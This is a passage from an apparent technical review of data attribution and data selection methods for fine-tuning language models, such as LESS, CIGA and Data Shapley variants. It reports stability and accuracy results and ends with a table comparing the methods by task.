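A similarity of 23% means that two subsets of the same size share about 37% of their members, so rewording the instructions for HellaSwag replaced about 63% of the data that LESS selected.

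CIGA, the paper's own method, picks one network layer whose gradients are strong but change little between the versions. It ranks the training examples by gradient similarity in that layer, then combines this ranking with one based on the meaning of the texts. The best layer was always near the middle of the network, and using it accounted for most of the improvement in stability. The test probably favours CIGA somewhat, because the method picks its layer for stability under such rewording. With Qwen3 on a multilingual question-answering task, however, LESS was more stable than CIGA, at 63% against 50%.

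More stable selection improved the fine-tuned models only slightly. Average performance after fine-tuning on the selected 5% was 2.1 percentage points higher than with a random 5% for LLaMA-2-7B and 1.0 points higher for Qwen3-4B. For Qwen3, the lead over LESS and TracIn was not statistically significant. Fine-tuning Qwen3 on the entire pool gave a worse average than a random 5%, so for this model, using less data helped about as much as selecting it carefully.

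*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) finds that the similarity of two gradients depends on the format of the answer rather than the content of the task. The effect appears in both pretraining and later training, and in models of different sizes. As a result, LESS tends to choose examples with the same answer format as the target. Xia and colleagues had argued that gradient similarity does not depend on such surface cues. Ordinary benchmarks cannot settle this disagreement because most tests of factual knowledge are multiple-choice, so selecting for format and selecting for knowledge lead to the same choices. Choosing examples with the right format can still raise a benchmark score, so a higher score is poor evidence that the method found relevant knowledge.

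Even a correct measure of past influence may be a poor guide to what a model should train on next. In the earlier one-parameter illustration of In-Run Data Shapley, two successive updates on the same example lowered the validation loss by 0.375 and 0.094, and a third would lower it by only 0.023. The example has the highest score in the run because the model learned from it, which is also why more training on it would help little. Past scores are more useful for training a new model on the same data than for continuing to train the current one.

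Chi and colleagues also tested their coverage method on instruction data, using it to choose 10,000 of 200,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 63.9%, compared with 62.8% for random selection and 62.9% for a strong method that scores each example separately by its similarity to the target. With three runs per method and a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, the one-point gain is probably real but small.

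### The comparisons by task

In the table below, "original" means Data Shapley with retraining and top-$m$ selection. Most rows name a method that did better in a direct comparison, but nobody ran that comparison for the last three.

| Task | Condition of the data | Variant | Evidence | Largest scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding wrong labels | Random flips | Data-OOB, not a Shapley value | Jiang and colleagues: best on most datasets and noise levels | 1,000 points |
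| Finding wrong labels | Random flips | Weighted Banzhaf | Li and Yu: average F1 of 0.65 against 0.35, with the weighting chosen afterwards | 2,000 points |
| Finding wrong labels | Random flips | KNN-Shapley | Jia and colleagues: fastest to find errors, and much cheaper | Small image and text datasets |
| Finding noisy features | Added random noise | LAVA, not a Shapley value | Jiang and colleagues: best overall, but uneven across datasets | 1,000 points |
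| Finding watermarks | 10% odd images | Highest KNN-Shapley value on any validation image | Jia and colleagues: better than all other methods tested | 10,000 images |
| Adapting to a new domain | Digits from another collection | KNN-Shapley | Jia and colleagues: 47.0% against 44.9% in one direction, level in the other | 1,000 images |
| Choosing a subset | Clean | Coverage score, not a Shapley value | Chi and colleagues: 0.828 against 0.820, larger gains for small subsets | 500 chosen points |
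| Choosing a subset with logistic regression | Clean or with flipped labels | NASH | Tian and colleagues: better on validation accuracy | 200 points |
| Choosing a subset for a language model | Clean or with flipped labels | NASH with FreeShap values | Tian and colleagues: better than top-$m$ selection with the same values, no retraining-based comparison | 25,000 reviews with BERT; Llama-2-7B on a smaller set |
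| Choosing instructions | Mixed quality | CIGA or coverage score | Gu and colleagues and Chi and colleagues: 1 to 2 points above random | 200,000 instructions, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Filtering pretraining text | Already cleaned | In-Run Data Shapley | *Data Shapley in One Training Run*: about 25% fewer updates to the same loss | 10 billion tokens, GPT-2 small |
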